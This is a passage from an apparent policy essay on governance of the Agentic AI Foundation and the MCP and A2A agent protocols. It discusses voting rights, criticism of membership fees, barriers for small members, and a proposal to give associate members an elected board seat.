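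Consumer organisations, universities and government bodies can join the foundation free of charge as associates if it approves them. They can propose working groups and take part in technical discussions, but they cannot vote. In MCP itself, members of the public can join discussions and eventually earn a position, but the rules reserve no place for users. A2A's committee intends its meetings to be open to the public, but only eight technology companies can vote.

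The fees drew criticism as soon as the foundation opened. On a W3C mailing list, Melvin Carvalho said it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. This is a fair defence of charging for membership, but it doesn't justify denying a vote to those who join without paying.

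Even paying members can find it hard to take part. Pineda (2026) writes in *A Stronger Voice* that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy" for many of them. A small charity would probably find it harder, since working groups take up staff time even when membership is free.

This does not prove that the maintainers neglect users. The companies with votes also need customers to trust their agents, and MCP's compulsory issuer check protects users who don't know it exists. But customers gain most from rules on consent, escalation and audit records, and both protocols leave much of this to the companies. The AAIF could give associate members a shared, elected seat on its board, as it already does for Gold members.
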